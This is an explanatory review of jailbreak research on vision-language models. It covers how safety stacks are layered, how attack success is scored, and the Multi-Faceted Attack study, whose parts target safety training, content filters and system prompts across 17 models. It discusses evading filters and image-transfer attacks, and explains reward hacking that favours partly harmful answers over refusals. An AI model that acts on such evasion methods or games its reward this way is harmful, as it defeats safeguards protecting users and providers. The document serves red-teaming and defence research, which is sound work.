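# Attacks on vision-language models that already have safety defences

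## Vision-language models, their safety layers and the attackers they face

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read receipts and charts, to describe photographs and, increasingly, to operate websites from screenshots. The companies that run these models protect each one with input and output filters, standing instructions, and training to refuse harmful requests. Together, these defences are the deployed model's safety stack. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give an answer its safety training should have refused.

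Images make jailbreaks harder to prevent because they give attackers a second input, which a defence built for text may not cover. Researchers have recently begun to study attackers who know about the defences and target them. One group built an attack on several safety layers at once and tested it on 17 models, and another retested twelve published defences against stronger attackers. The percentages reported in such work depend on how the vision-language model is built, what input each layer receives and who scores the results.

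### From image to answer

Suppose a user photographs a medicine box and asks, "How many of these may I take in a day?" The photograph goes first to the VLM's vision encoder, which cuts it into small squares called patches and computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. Together, these vectors form the image's representation. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of encoder designs, used patches of 14 by 14 pixels. At that size, an image 224 pixels square gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches, while one 448 pixels square gives the 1,024 needed for small print.

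The projector, which some makers call a merger, converts these vectors into a form the language model can use. In Qwen3-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the projector is a small two-layer network that combines each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one "visual token", so 1,024 patches become 256 visual tokens. Each token has the same width as the vectors the language model uses for pieces of text. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), vectors from three levels inside the encoder also pass through their own projectors into the first three layers of the language model.

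The language model then processes the picture in the same way as text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), summarising the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, describes the patch vectors as sitting in the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". An embedding is the vector that represents a piece of text. The model attends to the picture of the medicine box and the question together and writes its answer one token at a time.

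### Why so many encoders are alike

Most VLM developers start from an encoder that somebody else trained for another purpose. Much of the field uses encoders from two families, CLIP and SigLIP. CLIP's training pulled each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and pushed it away from those of the other captions in the same batch. SigLIP also learns by matching images to captions, but it scores each pair separately instead of normalising across the whole batch. According to *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), many later VLMs moved to SigLIP because this is more efficient.

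Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, overlap in the vision encoders they use. LLaVA-1.5 has a CLIP encoder and Qwen3-VL a SigLIP 2 encoder, according to *Counting Circuits* (2026). *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 has a SigLIP-style encoder and InternVL3.5 has one called InternViT. A survey, *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), names CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the three most popular encoders. Makers of closed commercial models mostly don't disclose such details, so the extent of the overlap among those models is largely a guess.

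Cost explains much of this. SigLIP 2 processed 40 billion image–text samples in training, which Brown and colleagues convert to about 10 trillion image tokens, and VLM makers can use it for free. Comparing encoders is expensive too. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had to train 210 VLMs to compare 70 encoders, each paired with three language models.

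Reusing a ready-made encoder is convenient but not necessary, and the practice may not last. Brown and colleagues found that, for the same total compute, an encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model did as well as a ready-made one. The ready-made encoder had no advantage even when they excluded the compute used to train it earlier. Kimi K3 already uses an encoder trained from scratch. Inkling was released without an encoder, although its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has one.

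Reused encoders also change with further training. The Qwen team started from the official SigLIP 2 parameters and adapted them to images of varying size. It then trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens, and finally trained the whole model together on roughly a trillion more. Two VLMs that start from the same encoder therefore end up with related encoders, and how much these differ depends on the later training.

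CLIP, the ancestor of current VLMs, is fragile without defences. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) brings together tests in which an undefended CLIP model recognised 83.9% of pictures in a standard set of food photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0.7% when an attacker could shift each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, far too little for a person to notice. These tests measured only image labelling, so they don't show whether the same attack would produce a harmful answer from a complete VLM, which also has a language model and safety layers after the encoder.

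### The safety layers, in the order a request meets them

A request first reaches the input filter. This content filter is a classifier, separate from the VLM, that scores each request and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. It can score only the parts of the request that the provider sends it. If a user sends a photograph of a medicine box and asks "How many of these may I take in a day?", a text-only filter cannot tell what "these" refers to. It also misses any writing inside the image, even though the VLM can read it. An image-only filter receives the photograph without the question.

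For its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes one check on the text, another on the input images and a combined analysis of both. An image generator is a different product from a VLM, but it also has to screen both text and images. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these checks cover everything the model reads, including uploaded files and web search results, so a user can trigger a block with content they never typed. Even these checks have to allow or block a request before the model has written its answer.

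The next layer is the system prompt, text that the provider or an app developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. It is part of the same sequence as the user's question and doesn't inspect anything, so it works only as far as the model follows it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) explains that conventional software separates trusted commands from untrusted input, whereas a language model processes both in one context, which makes it hard to ensure that the commands take priority. The paper studies text prompts, but visual tokens enter the same context.

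Safety training adjusts a model's parameters so that it tends to refuse harmful requests. Its great advantage is that it acts on the same combination of picture and words from which the model produces its answer. Its weakness is that the model may not refuse every time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and now old text model, in their original wording and without a jailbreak. The model refused every request when asked once, but when each was repeated 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them, according to the strictest of the study's three automated judges. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such training makes harmful answers improbable without ruling them out, but they leave this as a hypothesis because incoherent answers may account for some of the count.

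The output filter checks what the model has written. It does not need to recognise the attacker's trick, because dangerous instructions read the same however the attacker obtained them. But a filter that receives only the answer can tell little from "yes, the one on the left", which means nothing without the image. Chat services also show answers as the model writes them, so a filter may act after the user has seen part of an answer. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that when a Fable classifier fires halfway through, the part already sent stays, and a less capable model continues from there if the fallback option is on. OpenAI adds automated systems for GPT-5.6 that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal.

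### What the attacker has to work with

Attackers differ first in how much access they have to the model. An attacker with full access to its internals, as with any open-weight model, can calculate how each small change to the input changes the output. An attacker with only query access can just send inputs and read the outputs. But because some VLMs share encoders, an attacker without access to a commercial VLM's internals may still be able to download its encoder, or a closely related one, develop an attack on that encoder and then try it on the VLM. If the attack also works on the VLM, it is said to transfer.

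The programming interface for Fable 5 reports a refusal whether a classifier blocks a request or the model itself declines it. Bricken and colleagues note that when a classifier is responsible, an extra field usually names its kind, such as biology or cyberattacks. Honest developers need that information to route the request elsewhere, but attackers can also use it to learn which layer to work on.

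Hiding the layer also has drawbacks. At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its safeguards against using the model to develop competing AI systems "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026); the model would instead become less effective. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported its retreat within days. Anthropic's help page now lists these requests among those that visibly switch the user to another model. In June the company charged nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before any output, but it now bills for such blocks in biology and two other categories, with the stated aim of disrupting coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

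The most important distinction for judging a defence is between fixed and adaptive attacks. An attacker prepares a fixed attack without regard to the defence it will meet. An adaptive attacker, also called defence-aware, knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Against a safety stack, this can mean a multi-faceted attack, with several parts each aimed at a different layer. A defence that stops every fixed attack in a collection may be strong, or the attacks may not have been designed to get past it. This doubt applies especially to narrow defences, which their makers designed for or tested on a single kind of attack or a single layer.

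### What a success rate counts

Researchers usually measure attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a panel of people who vote on each answer, a classifier trained for the purpose, or a general language model with written marking instructions. Some studies use a cruder check and count any answer without stock refusal phrases as a success.

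The choice of scoring method can greatly change the measured success rate. In the experiment with 50 requests and 100 tries each, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 100% with the phrase check, 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with a language model. One author's reading, which they call informal, gave about 42%. The gap was wider for one jailbreak method, which scored 96.0% with the phrase check and 2.7% with the language model. In a sample of the answers, most only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

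Even a decent judge can mislead when its mistakes fall unevenly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected success rate as

measured rate = (*t* × *a*) + (*f* × (1 − *a*)),

where *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. They give the case of two systems that attackers truly break half the time, with a judge that is right on 80% of the answers from each. If *t* is 76% and *f* is 16% for one system, its measured rate is 46%. If they are 90% and 30% for the other, it comes out at 60%. A reader would conclude that one system is safer, and would be wrong.

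An attack's reported success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Many studies count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works. If each independent attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%, in which the higher rate was based on 392 answers per request and the lower on one. With a 1% chance of success per answer, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%.

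None of these numbers measures how a defence affects users who mean no harm. A filter that blocks every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. So an attack success rate should be reported with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that the defence blocks or refuses. A provider that lowers the filter's threshold to catch more attacks will also block more harmless requests.

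Take a filter that blocks 99% of attacks and 15% of harmless requests, and let 10,000 requests arrive, of which 10 are attacks. On average:

| | Attacks | Harmless requests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Blocked | 9.9 | 1,498.5 | 1,508.4 |
| Let through | 0.1 | 8,491.5 | 8,491.6 |

The filter catches almost every attack, but only about one in 152 of its blocks stops one, and the other 151 stop ordinary questions. For even half of the blocks to stop attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 15% to about 0.1%. Harmless requests also far outnumber attacks in real traffic, and Akinrele and Gowda warn that even modest false-alarm rates can make a safeguard unusable.

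The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system handles the blocked request. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, reasoning that misuse there could be catastrophic, and sent the blocked questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The announcement gives no figure for missed attacks, but it reports that the company verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful content.

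The 0.1 in the table is also somewhat doubtful because it assumes that ten people each try once. One person who keeps trying, with an independent 1% chance each time, has about a 60% chance of getting through within 90 attempts. An adaptive attacker, who learns from each block, should need fewer attempts.

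## An attack aimed at several safety layers, tested on 17 models

In *Multi-Faceted Attack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), researchers in Hong Kong and Beijing, test how much protection a full safety stack gives. They point out that earlier studies mostly tried to defeat a model's safety training or override its system prompt, and ignored the content filters that guard most deployed systems. One part of their attack reframes the harmful request to get past safety training, another targets the input and output filters, and a third uses the image to counteract the system prompt.

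The attacker in this study knows what kinds of defence to expect but cannot see inside the commercial models. In an earlier paper, *Effective Black-Box Multi-Faceted Attacks Breach Vision Large Language Model Guardrails*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that this attacker has full access to some open VLMs and filters, prepares the attack on those and relies on it to transfer. They did not tune the later version to each target either, so it falls between a fixed attack and a fully adaptive one.

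### How the test worked

Eight of the 17 VLMs were open-weight, ranging from the early research model MiniGPT-4 to Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The other nine were commercial: four from OpenAI, three from Google, Grok-2-Vision from xAI and SOLAR-Mini from Upstage. The test included no Anthropic model.

The harmful requests came from two public collections, HEHS and StrongREJECT, which together cover deception, illegal services, hate speech, violence, non-violent crime and sexual content. But the comparison across 17 models uses only HEHS. Nearly all the percentages in that comparison are multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with 40 requests per model.

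Yang and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Five annotators judged whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request, and the majority decided. The researchers also ran Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and counted an answer as harmful if the classifier flagged any part of it. For comparison, they tested six earlier attacks, five that use images and one, GPTFuzzer, that uses only text.

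### The results by model

The attack succeeded in 58.5% of attempts across all 17 models, as judged by human vote. The paper gives 52.8% for the commercial models, although the nine individual results average 52.2%. GPTFuzzer came close overall, at 54.3%, but scored zero on three of OpenAI's models.

| Model | Multi-faceted attack, human vote | Multi-faceted attack, classifier | GPTFuzzer, human vote |
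|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 47.5% | 22.5% | not run |
| GPT-4o | 42.5% | 30.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42.5% | 52.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 62.5% | 67.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.5% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| Google PaLM | 82.5% | 80.0% | not run |
| Grok-2-Vision | 90.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| SOLAR-Mini | 45.0% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Average, commercial | 52.2% | 58.3% | 38.2% (seven models) |
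| Average, eight open models | 65.6% | 61.9% | 68.4% |

The multi-faceted attack did better than the older GPTFuzzer on eight of the 15 models tested with both, and worse on the other seven. These results don't support the abstract's claim of "consistently outperforming existing methods". GPTFuzzer was also slightly ahead on the open models. The multi-faceted attack had its clearest advantage on OpenAI's models, where GPTFuzzer failed completely.

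Missing results make the commercial comparison look more favourable to the new attack than it was. The abstract reports a 34% lead over the second-best attack, GPTFuzzer, which the introduction describes as a relative improvement. But GPTFuzzer has no result for GPT-4V or PaLM, and PaLM was one of the easiest targets. On the seven commercial models tested with both attacks, the new attack averages 48.6% and GPTFuzzer 38.2%, a lead of about ten percentage points, or 27% in relative terms. Three of the image-based attacks also lack results for one or more commercial models.

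The commercial results cover models with different sets of safety layers. An appendix lists each model's publicly known layers, with no content filter for Grok-2-Vision or SOLAR-Mini and no system prompt for PaLM, although the summary beside it lists safety training, a system prompt and a filter for all nine models. For the six models with all three layers in their entries, the attack's average success rate by human vote is still high, at 42.1%. This is probably the fairest single figure for the attack against a full set of defences.

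Single results are also imprecise with only 40 requests. The attack succeeded on eight of them against GPT-4.1, or 20%. If the requests were a random sample of the harmful things people might ask, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 35%. So GPT-4.1 almost certainly resisted better than Grok-2-Vision, but it is less clear whether it resisted better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the attack succeeded 37.5% of the time.

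Two choices may have raised the figures for commercial models. The researchers tried two images on each of these models and reported the better result. HADES, a rival attack, had a similar advantage because its figures come from the 40 most effective of 200 attempts on each model. The researchers also tested PaLM and SOLAR-Mini through Poe, a service that offers many companies' chatbots, so those results may not reflect the makers' own safety settings.

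A more serious gap is that the paper does not report how often the commercial models answered the same requests without the attack. Six of the open models answered between 5% and 32.5% of them without it. If Grok-2-Vision did so at a similar rate, the attack does not account for all of the 90% success rate against that model.

### People and the classifier disagreed

The human vote and the classifier give similar average success rates, 58.5% and 60.0%, but only because their differences on individual models cancel out. The classifier counted twice as many successes as the annotators on GPT-4.1, and fewer than half as many on GPT-4V. The gap is wider for some rival methods. HIMRD, an image-based attack, scored 56.3% with the classifier and 22.4% with people. On PaLM, it scored 100% and 20%. Yang and colleagues observe that such methods often produce indirect or irrelevant answers because they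 have to rewrite the harmful request or turn it into a picture.

Answers to the multi-faceted attack are also hard to judge with a yes-or-no vote, because many mix harmful and harmless material. In one published example, Gemini 2.0 Pro surrounded instructions for a robbery with warnings never to follow them.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a finer scale. It gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how far it helps somebody carry it out. The robbery answer would score high on the first and low on the second. Other examples in the appendix argue for a contested opinion or spread medical misinformation, which is harmful in a different way from practical instructions. All of these count equally towards the 58.5%.

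The human vote deserves more weight than the automatic marking by Llama Guard 3, which is also one of the filters that the attack's second part got past in a separate test. If that part also misled Llama Guard 3 during marking, the automatic figures are too low for some models. Maple and colleagues found that automated judges often mark safe answers as unsafe, so the figures may also be too high for other models.

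### What each part contributes

Yang and colleagues ran each of the three parts alone on six of the open models. The percentages are success rates on HEHS.

| Model | No attack | Safety-training part | Filter part | Image part | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.5 | 72.5 | 32.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.5 | 65.0 | 17.5 | 50.0 | 77.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.0 | 57.5 | 37.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
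| Qwen-VL-Chat | 15.0 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 35.0 |
| NVLM-D-72B | 5.0 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 10.0 | 57.5 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 57.5 |
| Average, as published | 17.5 | 63.3 | 20.0 | 59.6 | 72.9 |

Either of two parts of the attack, used alone, achieves most of the increase from 17.5% to 72.9%. Yang and colleagues describe the parts as mutually reinforcing, but this holds for only three of the six models. On mPLUG-Owl2 and Llama 3.2 Vision, the full combination did no better than the best single part, and on Qwen-VL-Chat it did much worse, at 35% compared with 67.5% for the image alone. An attacker who knew in advance the best single part for each model would average 71.3%, almost as much as the full attack.

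The reason the combination failed on Qwen-VL-Chat is unclear. Yang and colleagues attribute the attack's failures mainly to weak models that cannot follow its instructions. Some small models replied with only a few words, and LLaVA-1.5 once wrote a placeholder where the hateful text should have been. Qwen-VL-Chat may have had trouble with three demands at once. But weakness can't explain the whole pattern, since the attack succeeded every time on MiniGPT-4, one of the oldest models, and least often on the far more capable GPT-4.1.

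The part of the attack aimed at safety training does not depend on exact wording. GPT-4o wrote four variants of it, and Grok-2-Vision gave harmful answers to between 80% and 90% of requests with every version. The paper states that the rate was at least 80% for both models in this test, but its own figures for Llama 4 Scout range from 55% to 67.5%.

The filter part added almost nothing, at 20.0% against 17.5% with no attack. This is expected, because the open models had no content filters to get past. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on the commercial models, so it remains unknown how much of the 42.5% on GPT-4o, for example, depends on the filter part.

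The closest thing to evidence is GPTFuzzer's failure on three OpenAI models. Yang and colleagues attribute it to strong content filters, which their own attack got past. They may be right, but GPTFuzzer dates from 2023, and they used a single text template that they had prepared on Llama 2-7B. OpenAI could also have trained its newer models to refuse requests of that form, and an outside tester usually sees only that the attempt failed.

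### The filters tested by themselves

Yang and colleagues tested the part of the attack aimed at filters on seven classifiers with no VLM attached. They report that its stronger version got past the classifiers in an average of 80.0% of cases on HEHS and 68.7% on StrongREJECT, but their individual results average 85.4% and 72.9%. They had also used two of the seven to prepare the attack, so only the other five really test transfer. On those five, the averages are 79.5% and 63.0%.

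The averages also obscure how much the results depended on the test set. Llama Guard 3 let through 100% of the HEHS cases but only 5% of the StrongREJECT cases, whereas OpenAI's moderation classifier let through 20% of HEHS and 50% of StrongREJECT. Google's ShieldGemma let through everything on both sets. A provider that had tested Llama Guard 3 only on StrongREJECT would have thought it nearly immune to this attack, even though it blocked none of the HEHS cases.

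The requests themselves probably matter. Three other attacks on Llama Guard 3 also did poorly on StrongREJECT, scoring 3.3% to 5%, but they scored 10% to 67.5% on HEHS. Some HEHS requests may be mild enough to fall near the classifier's threshold, so a small change is enough to get them through. The paper does not report how many requests each filter passed without an attack, which would help to settle this. It also gives no false-alarm rates, so OpenAI's classifier may have done better on HEHS simply because it blocks more requests of every kind.

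Another of the seven, SR-Evaluator, is a judge built to score answers in the StrongREJECT benchmark, and the attack misled it every time on both sets. Automated judges and content filters are often the same kind of classifier. An attack that gets past a filter may therefore also mislead the judge used to measure the attack's success, so researchers who study attacks on filters have particular reason to pay people to mark the answers.

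### Why a partly harmful answer can beat a refusal

Yang and colleagues also suggest that the first part succeeds because of how developers train models to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences by giving each answer a single number. The developer then trains the VLM to write answers that get higher numbers.

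Write *R*(*x*, *y*) for the score of answer *y* to request *x*. For an openly harmful request, a refusal should score highest. The first part of the attack changes the request so that a mixed answer, with some harmful and some harmless content, looks like a helpful reply. The explanation requires that, for the changed request *x*′,

*R*(*x*′, mixed answer) > *R*(*x*′, refusal).

Training compares each answer's score with the average score expected from the model, *V*(*x*). The difference, *A* = *R*(*x*, *y*) − *V*(*x*), is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, but limits how far each step can go.

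In the paper, one public reward model, RM-Mistral, gave GPT-4.1's refusals an average score of 0.04 and its mixed answers 1.53. If a model in training wrote each kind half the time, its expected score would be 0.785. The mixed answer would have an advantage of +0.745 and the refusal one of −0.745, so training would push the model away from refusing. Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking, the usual name for earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

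They tested the idea with three public reward models, Skywork, Tulu and RM-Mistral, on pairs of answers from six of the VLMs. The mixed answer outscored the refusal more often than not in all 18 combinations of VLM and reward model, with win rates from 57.5% to 97.5%. The lowest win rates are weak evidence because they correspond to 23 wins in 40 pairs, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in five. The average win rates of 68% for Skywork, 83% for Tulu and 87% for RM-Mistral are more convincing.

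This is indirect evidence about the commercial models. OpenAI, Google and xAI keep their reward models secret, and theirs may rank the same answers differently. A deployed VLM also doesn't use a reward model when it replies. It relies on what it learned in training, where the requests may have looked nothing like this attack. The explanation therefore assumes that the model learned a general preference for partial help over refusal and applied it to the new kind of request, which the experiment did not test.

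The comparison was also somewhat biased against refusals. The researchers collected refusals to direct harmful requests, then had the reward models score them as replies to the reframed requests. A one-line apology that ignores half of what the user asked may lose points for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would have used a careful refusal written in response to the reframed request.

GPT-4.1 does not fit the theory well. The reward models scored its mixed answers higher in between 87.5% and 97.5% of comparisons, the highest rates among the six VLMs, yet the full attack succeeded less often on GPT-4.1 than on any other model. If the 40 pairs came from the same 40 attempts, the annotators had accepted only eight of those answers as successful jailbreaks. Most of the answers that the reward models scored higher would then have been ones that people did not consider successes, and some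 of these may have deserved a higher score than a bare refusal.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found less agreement among reward models. It compared six, including the Skywork model that Yang and colleagues used. When the user stated a malicious purpose, several ranked a flat refusal first. On a second set of requests, which looked harmful on the surface, two models, one from the Tulu family, ranked full compliance first whatever the purpose.

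Zheng and colleagues also found that partial compliance was often the least favoured alternative to full compliance. This can be reconciled with the reward-hacking account, because their partial answers were deliberately vague and left out anything a malicious user could act on, whereas the attack produces answers that include the harmful part. Both studies indicate that a public reward model can't be relied on to rank refusal first.

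### Scoring helpfulness and safety separately

Yang and colleagues suggest reward designs that use separate signals for helpfulness and safety instead of a single number, but they did not build or test such a design.

Setting a minimum safety score could help. Suppose a refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, while a mixed answer scores 5 and −1. If the developer adds the two scores, the mixed answer wins by 4 to 3. If the developer instead asks for the most helpful answer with a safety score of at least 0, the refusal wins, however helpful the mixed answer is.

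The idea of scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately during training predates the attack. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes training text models with a preference model for each, and reports that the separation significantly improved safety. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images, with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. It reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than ordinary training from human feedback. Neither paper tests the multi-faceted attack.

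Two scores are not enough if the safety score averages over the whole answer, because a long harmless passage could then dilute a short harmful one. *Pragma-VL* (2026) avoids this with a scale from −2 to 2 that assigns −2 to any response containing explicitly dangerous instructions and 0 to a refusal without explanation. A mixed answer containing such instructions would therefore rank below the refusal, however responsible the rest of it was.

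OpenAI had already changed its method before *Multi-Faceted Attack* appeared. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and also credits helpfulness. GPT-5 was safer than the earlier model o3 on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and its remaining failures were less severe. Whether this removes the weakness depends on the size of the penalty. A mildly harmful but otherwise very useful answer could still outscore a refusal, and OpenAI would want that outcome for many borderline questions.

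### Newer models

Yang and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026. Several of the commercial models they attacked were already old by then, and newer models have since superseded all of them. OpenAI's strongest public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's is Gemini 4, and xAI now offers its Grok 4 series. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the field with them, belongs to a family the study did not cover. Nobody appears to have published a re-test of the full attack on any of these newer models.

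The results may not generalise. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates for text jailbreaks. They suggest several reasons, including that newer models may be less susceptible and that an attack prepared on one model family does not always transfer to others. In their own benchmark, eleven known attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7% on average across eight open-weight models. Yang and colleagues measured a far larger effect, but the benchmark excludes images and closed models, so it can't be used to check their figures.

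Text jailbreaks give some idea of how much commercial models have changed. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100 on resistance to three of them, where higher is safer. GPT-4o, one of the 17 targets, scored 51 overall, compared with 90 for GPT-5, 78 for Grok 4.1 and 70 for Gemini 3. But the improvement was uneven. Against PAIR, the only adaptive attack of the three, GPT-5 scored 75, Grok 4.1 scored 38 and Gemini 3 scored only 20, although Gemini 3 scored about 95 on each of the other two.

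There is less evidence for images. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) tests other image-based methods on models from late 2025 and 2026. With one of these methods, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied fully in 5.4% of attempts and refused in only 25.8%, while the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B complied fully in 16.7% and refused in only 12.4%. In about two-thirds of attempts or more, the models misunderstood the request in the image. A later model that reads images better would lose that accidental protection.

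## Do altered images carry over from one model to another?

The image part of the multi-faceted attack worked on several models that were not used to prepare it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a monoculture, in which so many VLMs rely on similar visual representations that an image that misleads one encoder "often fools the rest". If they are right, one image prepared on a free encoder could work against many companies' products.

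Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found contrary evidence in a larger study from the year before, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They prepared altered images on dozens of open VLMs, and the images almost never worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder.

### What the image did by itself

Yang and colleagues report that an image prepared on LLaVA-1.6 transferred to nine unseen models with a success rate of 44.3%, citing their main results. But every figure for their attack in those results comes from using all three of its parts together, so the 44.3% appears to include the effect of the text parts as well as the image. The 44.3% is also hard to reproduce, because the figures are all multiples of 2.5, and the average of nine such numbers can round to 44.2% or 44.4% but not to 44.3%.

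In the main test, three of the open models, including NVLM-D-72B, received an image prepared on a different model, InternVL-Chat. But NVLM-D-72B's encoder, InternViT, comes from the InternVL family, so its case was closer to an attack on a known encoder than to a test of transfer.

The separate test of the image alone gives better evidence, because the researchers used the same image, prepared on MiniGPT-4's encoder, for all six open models.

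| Model | Vision encoder | No attack | Image alone | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (source of the encoder) | EVA-CLIP, giant | 32.5% | 90.0% | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | CLIP, large | 17.5% | 50.0% | 32.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | CLIP, large | 25.0% | 85.0% | 60.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | CLIP, giant | 15.0% | 67.5% | 52.5 |
| NVLM-D-72B | InternViT | 5.0% | 47.5% | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Meta's own | 10.0% | 17.5% | 7.5 |

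The published average success rate is 59.6%, but this includes MiniGPT-4, where success does not count as transfer. The average for the other five models is 53.5%, compared with 14.5% without an attack. If each model received 40 requests, that is 107 successes in 200 attempts with the attack and 29 without it, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

However, encoder similarity only loosely predicts how well the image transfers. LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 have the same type of CLIP encoder, yet the image raised the success rate almost twice as much on mPLUG-Owl2. The success rate also rose more on NVLM-D-72B, whose encoder belongs to another family, than on LLaVA-1.5. On Llama 3.2 Vision, the image led to only about three more successes in 40 requests, which could easily be luck. A shared encoder may help an image transfer, but something else about these models clearly matters too.

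The researchers also tested only one image in this way. Their 200 attempts are good evidence of what that image does, but little evidence of how often a newly prepared image would transfer.

The paper reports no result for the image alone on any commercial model. Its appendix describes most commercial VLMs as having encoders derived from CLIP or from the vision transformer, and treats this as a monoculture. But the vision transformer is only a general design, in which the encoder cuts a picture into patches, and two encoders of that design can have entirely different parameters. Since the companies mostly keep their encoders secret, a monoculture among commercial models remains an assumption.

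The closest substitute is Visual-AE, a rival attack in the same study that uses an altered image prepared on MiniGPT-4. Judged by human vote, it succeeded in an average of 11.7% of attempts on the nine commercial models. Without no-attack figures for those models, that success can't be attributed to the image.

### Over 40 models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues investigated which features of two models allow an altered image to work on both. Most of their VLMs came from Prismatic, a research suite that offers many combinations of encoder, language model and training data. They added 18 new ones by pairing each of six language models with each of three encoder choices: CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP combined with DINOv2.

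The researchers used Claude 3 Opus to score each answer on whether it was both harmful and of practical use to someone with bad intentions. They compared the score for each altered image with the score for the original image, to account for requests that a model would have answered anyway.

The first test used images that were each altered to attack a single model, with 30 models in all. Every image worked on the model it was made for, across a wide range of requests, but none worked on any other model. This was true even when the two models shared an encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had received safety training.

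Attackers can often make attacks on other kinds of model transfer better by developing them against several models at once, in the hope of exploiting something the models share. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this by creating images against three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests the researchers had not used to create it, but failed on every model outside the group.

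*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that text jailbreaks did carry over among 16 Prismatic models, especially between those built on the same family of language model, so Prismatic models are not especially hard to attack in general.

Schaeffer and colleagues write that they "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist", and that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. Their study covers only open models, and its table of VLMs lists no safety training for any of them after vision was added.

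### Close relatives are the exception

The researchers found no transfer between ordinary pairs of models, so they tested four VLMs between which transfer should be easiest. All four started from the same encoder, the same language model and the same untrained projector. The first was trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus additional ones. An image prepared on the first model scored about 87.5% on that model. It raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, so roughly half of the effect carried over.

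Further training weakened the effect. The researchers prepared an image on a VLM that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions of the model, which had the same design but had trained for longer on the same data. On the version that had gone through the data three times, the score fell to about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% that the model reached without an attack.

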